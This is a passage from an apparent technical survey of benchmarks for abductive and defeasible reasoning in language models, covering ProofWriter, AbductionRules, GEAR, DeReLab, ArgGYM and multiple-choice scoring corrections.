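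The first condition has the same form as the completeness condition in inductive logic programming. In practice, the two tasks differ in h, which is a general rule in induction and usually a particular fact in abduction.

The definition does not rank hypotheses, whereas "inference to the best explanation" does. In Harman's 1965 account, we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any rival. He mentioned simplicity, plausibility and how much a hypothesis explains as criteria, but did not develop them. The philosopher Peter Lipton later described two stages, in which we produce a few plausible candidates and then pick the best. Salimi and colleagues organise their survey around these stages, while *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "inference to the best explanation" only for the second. A verifier that applies the logical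 definition can check whether a sentence qualifies as a candidate, but not whether it is the best one.

### Deleting a fact and asking for it back

The usual way to build a task is to start from a theory with nothing missing, such as this one:

```
1  The lamp is plugged in.
2  The lamp is switched on.
3  The lamp has a working bulb.
4  If a lamp is plugged in and switched on, it has power.
5  If a lamp has power and a working bulb, it shines.
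```

A solver uses lines 1, 2 and 4 to derive that the lamp has power, and then lines 3 and 5 to derive that it shines. The generator deletes a fact that this derivation needed, say line 1, and runs the solver again to confirm that "the lamp shines" no longer follows. It might still follow if the theory gave the lamp another source of power, such as a battery, and then there would be nothing to explain. The model is given lines 2 to 5 and the observation that the lamp shines, and has to supply the missing fact. The deleted line is the reference answer, so every task has at least one solution.

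Many tasks have more than one fact that would explain the observation. Here, "The lamp has power" also implies that the lamp shines, by lines 3 and 5. A program that compares answers with the deleted line would reject this answer, while one that recomputes the consequences would accept it. The answer is less informative because it doesn't explain why the lamp has power. To exclude such answers, a designer can forbid any fact that one of the rules could produce.

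Sun and Saparov use deletion in their generator, though they hide general rules as well as facts, so their test mixes abduction with induction.

### Answers that explain nothing

The bare definition also accepts answers that nobody would call explanations. Each answer below makes "the lamp shines" follow from lines 2 to 5 without contradicting the theory.

| Answer | Why it passes | What would exclude it |
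|---|---|---|
| The lamp shines | Every sentence entails itself | Forbidding the observation as an answer |
| The lamp shines and today is Tuesday | It contains the observation | Allowing only one simple fact |
| If the lamp is switched on, it shines | Line 2 already says that it is switched on | Allowing only facts, not rules |
| Whatever is the case, the lamp shines | The rule has no condition left to meet | Allowing only facts, not rules |

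Forbidding the observation as an answer is therefore not enough, since a model can include it in a longer sentence or a rule. Most designers also limit the form of the answer, and many limit its vocabulary. Tests that must allow more complex answers need other safeguards. For example, *ABD* (2026) requires a single formula that picks out the exceptional objects in several small worlds, and DeFAb requires an exception to preserve the theory's other predictions.

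These limits also exclude some good explanations. If the generator had deleted both line 1 and line 3, the right explanation would be that the lamp is plugged in *and* has a working bulb, but a test that allows only one fact would reject it.

### The first missing-fact tests

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes an early abduction task for language models, using short theories in simple English. In an example on the dataset's web page, the rule is "If something is big then it chases the dog", the observation is that the dog chases the dog, and the missing fact is that the dog is big.

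Tafjord and colleagues found the missing facts by searching for them instead of deleting facts. The vocabulary was small enough for a program to add every possible fact to the theory, one at a time, and use a theorem prover to check whether the observation then followed. The model had to list every fact that worked, excluding the observation itself, or answer "None". The lists averaged just over one fact, and the longest had 11.

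This method handles multiple answers well, because the list would include both "the lamp has power" and "the lamp is plugged in". But the task's definition doesn't require the added fact to be consistent with the theory. Some theories contain rules with negative conclusions, so a fact that makes the observation follow could in principle contradict something else in the theory and still count as correct.

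Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model on these questions. It gave exactly the right list for 94.5% of questions in one test set and 93.5% in another. It did worse when the chain of reasoning was longer. In the first set, it found 98% of the missing facts that led to the observation in one step, but 76% of those that needed four. It also did worse on theories about electricity written by people, scoring 62% on one of them.

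In *AbductionRules*, Young, Bao and colleagues (2022) asked for a single missing fact instead of a full list. Each rule has three conditions, and the theory states that an animal or person meets two of them. For example, a squirrel is quiet and kind, and anything smart, quiet and kind is also round. The observation is that the squirrel is round, so the answer is that it is smart. In the hardest versions, they added rules that could also explain the observation but would need two or three missing facts, to teach models to prefer the simpler explanation.

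The first grading method, exact match with the reference answer, failed many answers because of their format. Every model trained only on animals scored 0% on people. One of these models named the right property in 66% of cases on one test set, but failed because it wrote sentences like "The Bob is small".

Young and colleagues also concluded that a model trained on the simplest animal set had learned some abduction and some shortcuts specific to the data. It scored 100% on that set, 48% when the rules had varied wording and order, and 29% when there were also competing rules. They noted that a model that always picked the property in a fixed position would have dropped to about a third at each step, whereas this one dropped to roughly half. For future work, they suggested checking whether the observation follows from the model's answer, as a verifier does.

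Both tests are still in use. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the survey, tested eight newer models on 27 datasets, including ProofWriter. When asked to write out their reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 40% on ProofWriter, Gemini-3.8-Flash 44% and the small Gemma-4-E2B 53%. The T5 model from 2020 probably did so much better because it had trained on thousands of these questions and had learned what form the answer should take.

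Gemma-4-E2B is also unlikely to reason better than GPT-5.6-Luna, since with written reasoning it averaged 44% over all the tasks and GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 63%. Without written reasoning, Gemma-4-E2B scored only 15% on ProofWriter. The scores may depend heavily on whether a model uses the answer format the exact-match grader requires. They also rest on only 50 questions, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

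### Working out what changed in a formal system

In a newer design, the hypothesis is a change to the rules. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduced Elenchos in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*. A model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second copy in which the program may have altered some rules. It has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, what. According to Salimi and colleagues in *AbductionBench*, the model investigates by running its own tests on the system and must choose its diagnosis from a fixed range of possible alterations.

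Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often detected an alteration but had trouble identifying it. When several alterations interacted, models frequently found only some of them. Allowing models to reason at greater length improved results modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Noticing a change is easier than identifying it. If a calculator gives 0 for 2 + 2, something has clearly changed, but the plus key might now subtract, always give 0, or give 0 only when the two numbers are equal. Trying 5 + 2 would distinguish these possibilities, because they predict 3, 0 and 7. One odd result is enough to detect a change, but to identify it the model must think of the alternatives and choose a test that separates them. Guessing also helps more with a yes-or-no question than with a choice among many alterations. The gap therefore comes partly from the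 task itself and would probably appear with human participants too.

Elenchos has an advantage over the missing-fact tests because the program altered the rule that the model has to find. The correct answer is therefore the cause of the odd behaviour, not merely a sentence from which the behaviour follows. This works only if no two alterations give the same results on every permitted test, since the model could not tell such alterations apart.

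### Scoring a set of hypotheses

He, Wu and colleagues (2025) use no reference answer in *GEAR*. They argue that "best explanation" has no fixed meaning, since people sometimes want the simplest hypothesis and sometimes the most novel, so a test with one approved answer builds in its annotators' preferences. They also argue that science benefits from keeping several explanations under consideration until an experiment can decide between them. GEAR therefore asks a model for as many different hypotheses as it can produce and scores the whole set.

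Each hypothesis is a small program f that turns inputs into outputs, and the observations are examples of inputs with their outputs. By the distinction drawn above, this is closer to induction, because f is a general rule. He and colleagues call it abduction in Peirce's broad sense of forming hypotheses to account for observations. They use three measures:

- *Consistency* means that f gives the right output for every observation. This is different from the logical consistency in the definition of abduction.
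- *Generalizability* is the share of a fixed set of inputs, S, for which f gives any output at all.
- *Diversity* is how much the hypotheses that fit the observations disagree with one another on S.

Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A table listing these three pairs fits the observations but gives no output for any other input. Reversing the digits also fits, since 001 is 1, and it gives an output for every whole number. The rule "always 1" gives an output for every number of any kind, so GEAR rates it as more general.

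He and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. The first, γ, is the average number of different outputs that the hypotheses give for an input. The second, β, compares each pair of hypotheses and averages the result:

β = average of 1 − |Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is the set of all input–output pairs that hypothesis i produces on S. For example, let S contain the inputs 0, 1 and 2. One hypothesis gives the outputs 1, 2, 3 and another gives 1, 2, 2. They agree on two inputs and differ on the third, so γ is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. They share two of their four distinct pairs, so β is 1/2.

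He and colleagues gave nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, 1,500 problems from four existing benchmarks of number lists, coloured grids and objects that switch a device on. A model could keep proposing hypotheses for a problem until it had produced three bad ones. A hypothesis was bad if the program could not run it, if it contradicted an observation, or if it largely repeated earlier ones. Of the 50,340 hypotheses the models wrote, 17,835 (35%) fitted the observations. Most failures contradicted an observation, and 4,346 were format errors.

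He and colleagues also report that tests with a single approved answer mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. This figure seems to come from an analysis that took hypotheses fitting one to four observations and checked them against further examples from the same problem. If so, many of the rejected hypotheses had made false predictions. They were reasonable guesses at the time, but rejecting them on further evidence is not necessarily unfair.

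The main weakness of GEAR's measures is that they reward a hypothesis for making predictions, whether or not the predictions are true. The table of three pairs scores badly only because it makes no predictions for other inputs, and a model can easily fix that. The model could write "1, 10 and 100 give 1, and everything else gives 0", then the same with "everything else gives 2", then with 3, and so on. These hypotheses all fit the observations, cover every input and disagree with one another almost everywhere, so they would get nearly perfect scores for diversity, and the model would never have to stop. GEAR's measures thus allow the empty explanation that designers had excluded from missing-fact tests.

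He and colleagues do have evidence that their scores are meaningful for hypotheses written by models. In most settings, when two hypotheses both fitted the observations, the one with the higher combined score was more likely to predict hidden examples correctly. This advantage shrank as the number of hidden examples rose from one to four.

They also used the scores to train three small models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three, rose from 0.9% to 10.1% on hidden examples from new problems. Much of this gain may come from formatting, since the share of its answers that the program could read rose from 15% to 97%. The training used comparisons between hypotheses that the nine models had already written, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model could search for high-scoring answers during training, as the OLMo model did with the train puzzles.

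### Causes and plausibility

An ordinary explanation of an event usually gives its cause, but entailment does not distinguish causes from signs. Suppose the lamp theory also contained the rule "if the wall behind a lamp is lit up, the lamp shines", which is sensible for someone who can see only the wall. A verifier would then accept "the wall behind the lamp is lit up" as an explanation of why the lamp shines, although the lamp lights the wall. Most rules in ProofWriter and AbductionRules have no causal meaning, such as a rule for concluding that a squirrel is round because it is smart, kind and quiet.

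Logical abduction also ignores how plausible a hypothesis was before the observation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how much this leaves out:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o).

Here P(h | o) is the probability of the hypothesis given the observation, and P(h) is its probability beforehand. If T and h together entail o, and we take T as certain, then P(o | h) is 1. This holds for every hypothesis the verifier accepts, so their values of P(h | o) can differ only because of P(h), which the theory does not specify. In a medical theory where both a cold and a rare tropical disease entail a cough, the verifier would give the two diagnoses equal credit.

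The designers mostly accept these limits. Tafjord and colleagues call their task a restricted form of abduction. Young and colleagues wanted to test whether models can reason from supplied knowledge, because earlier tests such as αNLI relied on the model's memory for all background knowledge. They suggested adding probabilities over several explanations, but few later tests have done so. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues compare 25 published versions of abductive and related tasks and find only one, a chemistry test called MolQuest, that scores how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The objection by He and colleagues to a single "best" answer is a good reason not to rank hypotheses by one fixed standard, but it doesn't justify treating a cold and a tropical disease as equally likely.

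AbductionBench covers more of ordinary explanation by including medical cases, detective stories and computer failures, where causes and plausibility matter, but a program cannot check most of its written answers. Salimi and colleagues name only two written-answer tasks whose answers can be formally checked, ProofWriter and a logic dataset called UniADILR. For most of the others, a language model judges whether the answer matches the reference explanation. The researchers reviewed samples of the model's judgments but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

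One of these tasks tests whether a model changes its explanation as evidence comes in, which a task with a fixed theory and a single observation cannot test. The model reads about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names the likely culprit after each one. It gave the same name every time in 78.5% of 400 runs, and moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, started at 40% correct and ended at 44%. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models stick to their first explanation. However, they had turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for this task, so the models might revise their answers more often with more reasoning.

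## Defeasible inference: withdrawing a conclusion when an exception appears

In a test of defeasible inference, adding a fact can remove a conclusion, whereas in a test of abduction, adding the right fact makes an observation follow. For example, the conclusion that Tweety flies no longer holds once we add that Tweety is a penguin. A further fact can restore the conclusion, such as that someone put the wrong label on the cage and Tweety is a canary. Most new facts, such as Tweety's age, should change nothing. A model can therefore fail by keeping a conclusion it should drop or by dropping one it should keep.

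A program needs exact rules for which conclusions still hold before it can score the answers. Defeasible logic and structured argumentation provide such rules, and the Tweety example can illustrate both.

### Defeasible logic

The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic from the 1980s onwards. A theory in this logic has five ingredients:

- facts, such as "Tweety is a bird";
- strict rules (→), which have no exceptions;
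- defaults (⇒), which normally hold;
- defeaters (⇝), which can block a conclusion but never establish one;
- priorities (>), which settle conflicts between two rules.

Here is a theory about Tweety:

```
r1   penguin   →  bird
r2   bird      ⇒  flies
r3   penguin   ⇒  not-flies
r4   hurt-wing ⇝  not-flies
r3 > r2
```

Both r3 and r4 are exceptions to r2. Rule r4 is only a defeater, because a hurt wing is a reason to doubt that a bird flies but not enough to conclude that it doesn't.

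If facts and strict rules alone prove a conclusion, it stands. Otherwise, the solver accepts a conclusion q if it passes three checks:

1. There is a strict rule or default for q whose conditions the solver has already proved.
2. Facts and strict rules alone do not prove the opposite of q.
3. Every rule against q, including any defeater, either has a condition that the solver cannot prove or loses on priority to a rule for q that applies.

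Suppose the only fact is *bird*. Rule r2 supports *flies*, and no strict rule proves the opposite. Rules r3 and r4 could block that conclusion, but neither applies because the solver cannot prove *penguin* or *hurt-wing*. The solver therefore concludes *flies*.

Adding the fact *hurt-wing* makes rule r4 apply. Because r2 has no priority over r4, *flies* fails the third check and the solver withdraws it. The solver does not conclude *not-flies* either, because r4 is a defeater, which cannot establish a conclusion, and r3 still doesn't apply.

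If the only fact is *penguin*, r1 gives *bird*, so r2 applies again. But r3 also applies and outranks r2, so the solver derives *not-flies* instead of *flies*. Without the priority, r2 and r3 would block each other, and the solver would derive neither *flies* nor *not-flies*.

The logic program for Tweety in the first section included the exception in the default, as "bird, not penguin". In defeasible logic, one can add an exception without rewriting the default.

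### Structured argumentation

Structured argumentation reaches conclusions by building whole arguments and working out which survive attack. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called ASPIC+. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative, ASPIC−, in a tool for exploring legal and everyday disputes.

An argument starts from premises and applies strict rules or defaults until it reaches a conclusion. Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird, the label on the cage says "penguin", and the keeper says the label is wrong. We can then build these arguments:

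- A: Tweety is a bird, and birds normally fly, so Tweety flies.
- B: Tweety is a penguin, and penguins normally don't fly, so Tweety doesn't fly.
- C: Tweety is not a penguin.

If we also learn that Tweety has a hurt wing, we can add a fourth:

- D: Tweety has a hurt wing, so the rule that birds fly doesn't apply to Tweety.

One argument can attack another in three ways. It *rebuts* the other if it contradicts a conclusion the other reached by default, as A and B do to each other. It *undermines* the other if it contradicts a disputable premise, as C does to B. It *undercuts* the other if it concludes that one of the other's defaults does not apply, as D does to A. D supports neither answer to whether Tweety flies, so it has the same function as the defeater r4.

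Bowers and colleagues give an example of an undercut from a real lawsuit, *Popov v. Hayashi*, in which two men claimed the same baseball. One default lets a reasoner conclude from Popov's testimony that he had full control of the ball. Another rule blocks that default because his testimony was inconsistent, but it does not show that he lacked control.

Preferences then determine which attacks succeed. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if the attacker is weaker than its target, while an undercut always succeeds. If the rule about penguins outranks the rule about birds, B defeats A but A does not defeat B. If we trust the keeper more than the label, C defeats B.

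The last step is to decide which arguments to accept. Nearly all of ArgGYM uses *grounded semantics*, which gives every theory exactly one answer:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Ignore the rejected arguments and repeat until nothing changes. Whatever is left is undecided.

With only A and B, nothing defeats B, so we accept B, reject A, and conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. If we add C, which nothing defeats, we accept C and reject B. That leaves A without a defeater, so we accept A and conclude that Tweety flies. If we also add D, we reject A, and no accepted argument remains on either side.

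If neither rule outranked the other, A and B would defeat each other, and without C or D both would stay undecided. ArgGYM gives every claim one of three statuses. A claim is *justified* if we accept some argument for it, *overruled* if every argument for it is defeated, and *undecided* otherwise.

Designers also have to choose how to compare the strength of arguments that chain several defaults. Suppose a weak default lets us infer "Tweety is a penguin" from Tweety's silhouette, and a strong one lets us infer "Tweety doesn't fly" from that. Under the *last-link* principle the argument is strong because its final default is strong, but under the *weakest-link* principle it is weak because its first default is weak. ArgGYM includes problems of both kinds and specifies which principle the model should use.

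### Single-step defaults and generics

The simplest test checks whether a model accepts a default inference. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of default reasoning. Their rules were *generics*, general statements such as "birds fly" that don't use a word like "all" or "most".

Generics allow exceptions, but you can't tell whether one is true just by counting cases. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, even though most Canadians are. A model therefore can't treat a generic as a statement about "all" or "most" cases.

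One of the patterns is the basic Tweety inference. Another, the Nixon diamond, has two defaults in conflict: Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. We should conclude neither that he is a pacifist nor that he is not. In a third, heavy blocks are normally on the table and blocks A and B are both heavy, but A is not on the table. We should still conclude that B is on the table, because the exception concerns only A.

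Kirkpatrick and Sterken took the correct answers from experts in the research literature, not from a solver. They note that ordinary people disagree with some of these answers. For example, people often refuse to apply a default to an individual that is already an exception to another default.

Each pattern had 20 examples in ordinary words and 20 with invented words, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models' answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.95 across the core patterns, so they did not depend much on prior knowledge about birds or Quakers.

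On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, but seven models scored close to 50%, which is what random guessing would give. The right answer is "no" for only three of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said "yes" would score about 80%. This makes the scores of Phi-2 (80.1%) and Llama 2 Chat 13B (79.9%) less impressive than they look.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it. They read the wrong answers of three models and found that the written reasoning often treated a generic as a universal rule, required deductive proof or relied too much on statistics.

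The change in score varied widely between models. Yi Chat 34B and the two larger Llama 2 models fell by 33 to 42 points and together account for more than half of the total drop. Without them, the mean drop is under 6 points. The two Llama 2 models had started near the score a model would get by always answering "yes", so their falls may reflect a change in how they answered more than a loss of reasoning ability. Still, 14 of the 18 models did worse. The main exceptions were the two versions of GPT-4o, which gained 5 and 17 points.

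Newer models have superseded all 28. The set consists of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, and older open models from Mistral, Microsoft and 01.AI. None was a reasoning model of the kind that now leads most benchmarks. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, among others, for future work. The drop is therefore evidence about prompting older models to reason, not about models trained to reason.

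They also asked some questions twice, once about whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference and once about whether it followed deductively. For the basic Tweety pattern, the right answers are "yes" and "no" respectively. The models were right 80.5% of the time about reasonable inference, but only 25% of the time about deduction. A high score on default inferences may therefore come from treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or from a tendency to answer "yes". To distinguish these from default reasoning, a test has to introduce exceptions.

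### Older tests and their current scores

Four earlier benchmarks do this in different ways. Deveci and colleagues ran all four on the same 12 configurations, each an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with a particular reasoning setting. The table gives half of their results, in percent.

| Model | BoardgameQA | LogicNMR | DEFREASING | Belief-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 78.7 | 34.7 | 83.0 | 50.6 |
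| Gemma 4 31B | 84.8 | 98.7 | 76.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.3 | 94.7 | 69.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 98.4 | 73.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 93.5 | 98.9 | 74.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 96.5 | 98.7 | 70.1 | 49.9 |

BoardgameQA, which Mehran Kazemi and colleagues published in 2023, gives a model contradictory information and states which source to prefer. Eight of the 12 configurations now score at least 90%.

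LogicNMR, by Yeliang Xiu, Zhanhao Xiao and Yongmei Liu (2022), states its default rules explicitly and then updates the facts. Ten configurations score between 91% and 99%, so the test no longer separates them. Only the two smallest Gemma models score lower, at 35% and 40%.

DEFREASING, by Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown (2025), tests whether language models can judge if members of a class inherit its properties when there may be exceptions. The models in the table score between 70% and 83%, and the smallest scores highest. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's errors come from one of the five question types, which makes up 31% of the test. The model scored 5% on that type and at least 92% on each of the others. Such consistent errors suggest that it interprets these questions differently from the test's designers.

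Belief-R, by Bryan Wilie and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for keeping conclusions that should stand and one for revising those that should not, so a model that never revises anything gets 50%. All 12 configurations score between 48% and 51%. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, kept 97% of the conclusions it should have kept but revised only 2% of those it should have revised. Models that took the original rule to have no exceptions would behave the same way.

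These results suggest that current models handle exceptions well when the prompt explicitly states the rules and priorities. In Belief-R, models have trouble after they have already given an answer.

### One new fact per turn

DeReLab, a program by Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (*DERELAB*, 2026), generates conversations that start with background rules and a question, then reveal one fact per turn. After each fact, the model answers the question again with "yes", "no" or "unknown".

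All the names are invented, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so that a model cannot rely on prior knowledge, such as the fact that penguins don't fly. A conversation might begin with the rules that kitylus are normally green and that atools are kitylus that are not green. Mip is a kitylu, so the answer to "Is Mip green?" is "yes". The next turn adds that Mip is an atool, so the answer should change to "no".

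The program represents the rules and facts as a network. After every turn, it traces the paths from the individual to the property, checks whether any are blocked, and works out the correct answer. The main test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 question turns. A third use chains of defaults, sometimes with conflicting sources of different reliability. The rest use hierarchies of classes, in which an exception for one branch should not affect neighbouring branches.

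Sadhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when a new fact supported the "yes" it had just given with its accuracy when the fact defeated that answer. GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5% of the time after a defeating one. The table gives the gap for eight of the ten configurations.

| Model | Gap on chains of defaults (points) | Gap on hierarchies (points) |
|---|---|---|
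| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −1 | 31 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for what one already thinks and resist evidence against it, but the gap does not establish that. The model should keep its previous answer after a supporting fact and change it after a defeating one. A model that ignored every new fact and repeated its last answer, or one that always said "yes", would therefore have a gap of 100 points while treating both kinds of evidence the same way.

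GPT-5.1's results fit this simpler account. It kept its first answer throughout in 43% of the default conversations where the correct answer changed. It was also among the best models at ignoring irrelevant facts. On branching hierarchies, it wrongly changed its answer in fewer than 1% of turns with irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Sadhu and colleagues ran only one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended reasoning. Its gap on defaults fell from 67 points without reasoning to 1 with it. But GPT-5-mini, the only other model run with reasoning, had a gap of 67 points, so reasoning does not always remove the problem. GPT-5.1 was run only without extended reasoning, and its result may not hold with reasoning switched on.

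In the conversations about defaults, the model also had to say after each turn whether the new fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. When a fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly said it weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but changed its answer correctly only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models understand the new fact but fail to act on it.

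Part of the mismatch may come from the wording. In ordinary English, evidence can weaken a claim without overturning it. Someone who hears that a usually reliable bus is running late has less reason to expect it to be on time tomorrow, but may still expect it to be. A model that answers "weakened" and "yes" contradicts DeReLab's rules, under which the new fact defeats the conclusion outright, but the two answers do not clearly contradict each other.

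The order of the questions also matters. Normally, the model answered the main question first and then described the effect of the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for five models, four recognised weakening facts much less often. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B from 80% to 41%. The fifth, Gemma-4-E4B, rose from 0% to 35%, but it had originally scored 0% because it didn't use the required words. If these models had first understood the fact and then failed to apply it, asking about the fact first should have made little difference. Their ability to recognise a weakening fact seems to depend on having just worked through the main question.

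The reversal also changed some of the gaps. Gemma-4-26B-A4B went from no gap on defaults to one of 26 points. Generating new conversations of the same kind, however, hardly affected the scores. A model's DeReLab result is therefore stable for a given set of questions but can change a great deal with their order.

### Many arguments at once

DeReLab conversations test one conclusion at a time, whereas ArgGYM tests reasoning about many interacting arguments. Its 1,440 problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks, use theories like the Tweety example, but nearly all are written in symbols, with random names such as "ls2" in place of birds and penguins.

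Six of the tasks ask for an analysis. The model may have to translate a description into formal rules, write out the argument for a claim, or explain where the support for a claim fails. It may also have to give the status of several claims, say which claims a different semantics would accept, or predict which claims change after an update.

In the other six, the model has to change the theory. Four of these require it to add preferences that produce a requested outcome, overturn a justified claim, rescue a claim under attack, or overturn and rescue claims at once. The last two require it to establish the opposite of a claim, and they differ in what it may add. The verifier applies the changes and recomputes every status, so any permitted change that works can pass. A second, independently written program reproduced the stored statuses.

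Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models in 42 configurations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came next with 62.9%, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 45.0%, and none of the other 15 models reached 40%. The study did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

More reasoning effort usually helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.4% to 29.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better at medium effort than at high.

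A solution is complete only if every part is right. Deveci and colleagues also report a partial score, which measures how much of the answer is right and often differs widely from the complete success rate. For the analysis tasks, the table gives the complete success rate in percent, followed by the partial score out of 100.

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
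| Translate a description into rules | 99.2 / 97.5 | 22.5 / 64.1 |
| Write out the argument for a claim | 85.8 / 94.3 | 50.0 / 60.1 |
| Explain why support for a claim fails | 57.5 / 93.6 | 39.2 / 86.6 |
| Give the status of several claims | 61.7 / 97.1 | 35.8 / 88.7 |
| Apply a different semantics | 98.3 / 99.8 | 22.5 / 82.2 |
| Predict the effect of an update | 86.7 / 98.3 | 15.0 / 71.8 |

On claim status, Qwen3.5-27B had a partial score of 88.7 but got every claim right in only 35.8% of problems. A model that judged ten claims independently, with an 89% chance of getting each one right, would show a similar gap, getting all ten right only 31% of the time. Deveci and colleagues found that complete success was usually higher than this kind of calculation predicts, because mistakes cluster in particular problems. The gap is therefore not evidence that models can judge single claims but have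 some further difficulty in combining them.

Partial scores can also make weak models look better than they are. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 E2B scored 52 on claim status but solved only 4% of the problems. Complete success is the better measure when one wrong status would lead to a wrong decision, while the partial score is more useful for seeing how far off a model was.

Formatting errors explain very little of the failure, unlike in some of the induction and abduction tests. Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks and found only six that were correct but in the wrong layout. About 83% contained at least one wrong judgement. On the claim-status task, mistakes were more common for claims that needed a long derivation or whose correct status was "undecided". Qwen3.5-27B's complete success rate on this task fell from 72.5% on the five simplest levels to 10.0%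 on the five most complex, while its partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5.

More effort did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash explain why a claim fails, although it helped on most other analysis tasks. The model solved exactly 57.5% of these problems at low, medium and high effort, with a partial score of about 93 each time. The verifier compares each explanation with a stored reference answer, including every point of failure and the kind of attack. The model may consistently read some part of the instructions differently from the test's designers, which could explain the plateau. It is hard to distinguish such a misreading from a real limit on the model's reasoning without looking at the failed answers.

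Most models did better under the last-link principle than under weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% under last-link and 71.8% under weakest-link, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 50.1% and 28.5%. The two sets of problems used different theories, which could explain some of the difference. Deveci and colleagues therefore gave Qwen3.5-4B the claim-status problems again with the principle switched. Its score on the weakest-link theories rose from 16.7% to 26.7% under last-link, while its score on the last-link theories fell from 23.3% to 20.0% under weakest-link, a drop small enough to be chance.

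The hardest problems require a model to add preferences under the weakest-link principle, and every one needs a preference between premises. No configuration solved more than 26.7% of them, and 31 of the 42 configurations solved at most two of the 60 problems. Qwen3.5-4B still solved none after Deveci and colleagues trained it using the verifier's verdicts.

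## How the permitted answers shape the score

A score depends on the kind of answer a test permits as well as on the model's reasoning. Some tests give the model a set of candidate answers to choose from, while others have it write its own hypothesis in a rule language. Most configurations solved almost none of ArgGYM's 60 hardest preference problems, but if each problem had come with six sets of preferences, one of them correct, random guessing would have solved about ten.

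### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score p is

p = k + (1 − k)/m,  so  k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

With six options, a score of 75% gives k = (0.75 − 0.167)/0.833 = 0.70, meaning the model solved 70% of the questions and got another 5% right by chance. With two options, as in αNLI, the same score gives k = 0.50.

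The formula assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that solves half the questions, and narrows each of the others down to two options before guessing, also scores 75%. The formula still returns 70%, although the model solved only 50%. Corrected scores make tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, but a model still gains from ruling options out.

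### Options that give the answer away

A model may also find the right option without using the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often this is possible in widely used general-knowledge tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions outside its training set. The last column applies the correction above to their results.

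| Test | Options | Chance | Score from options alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |

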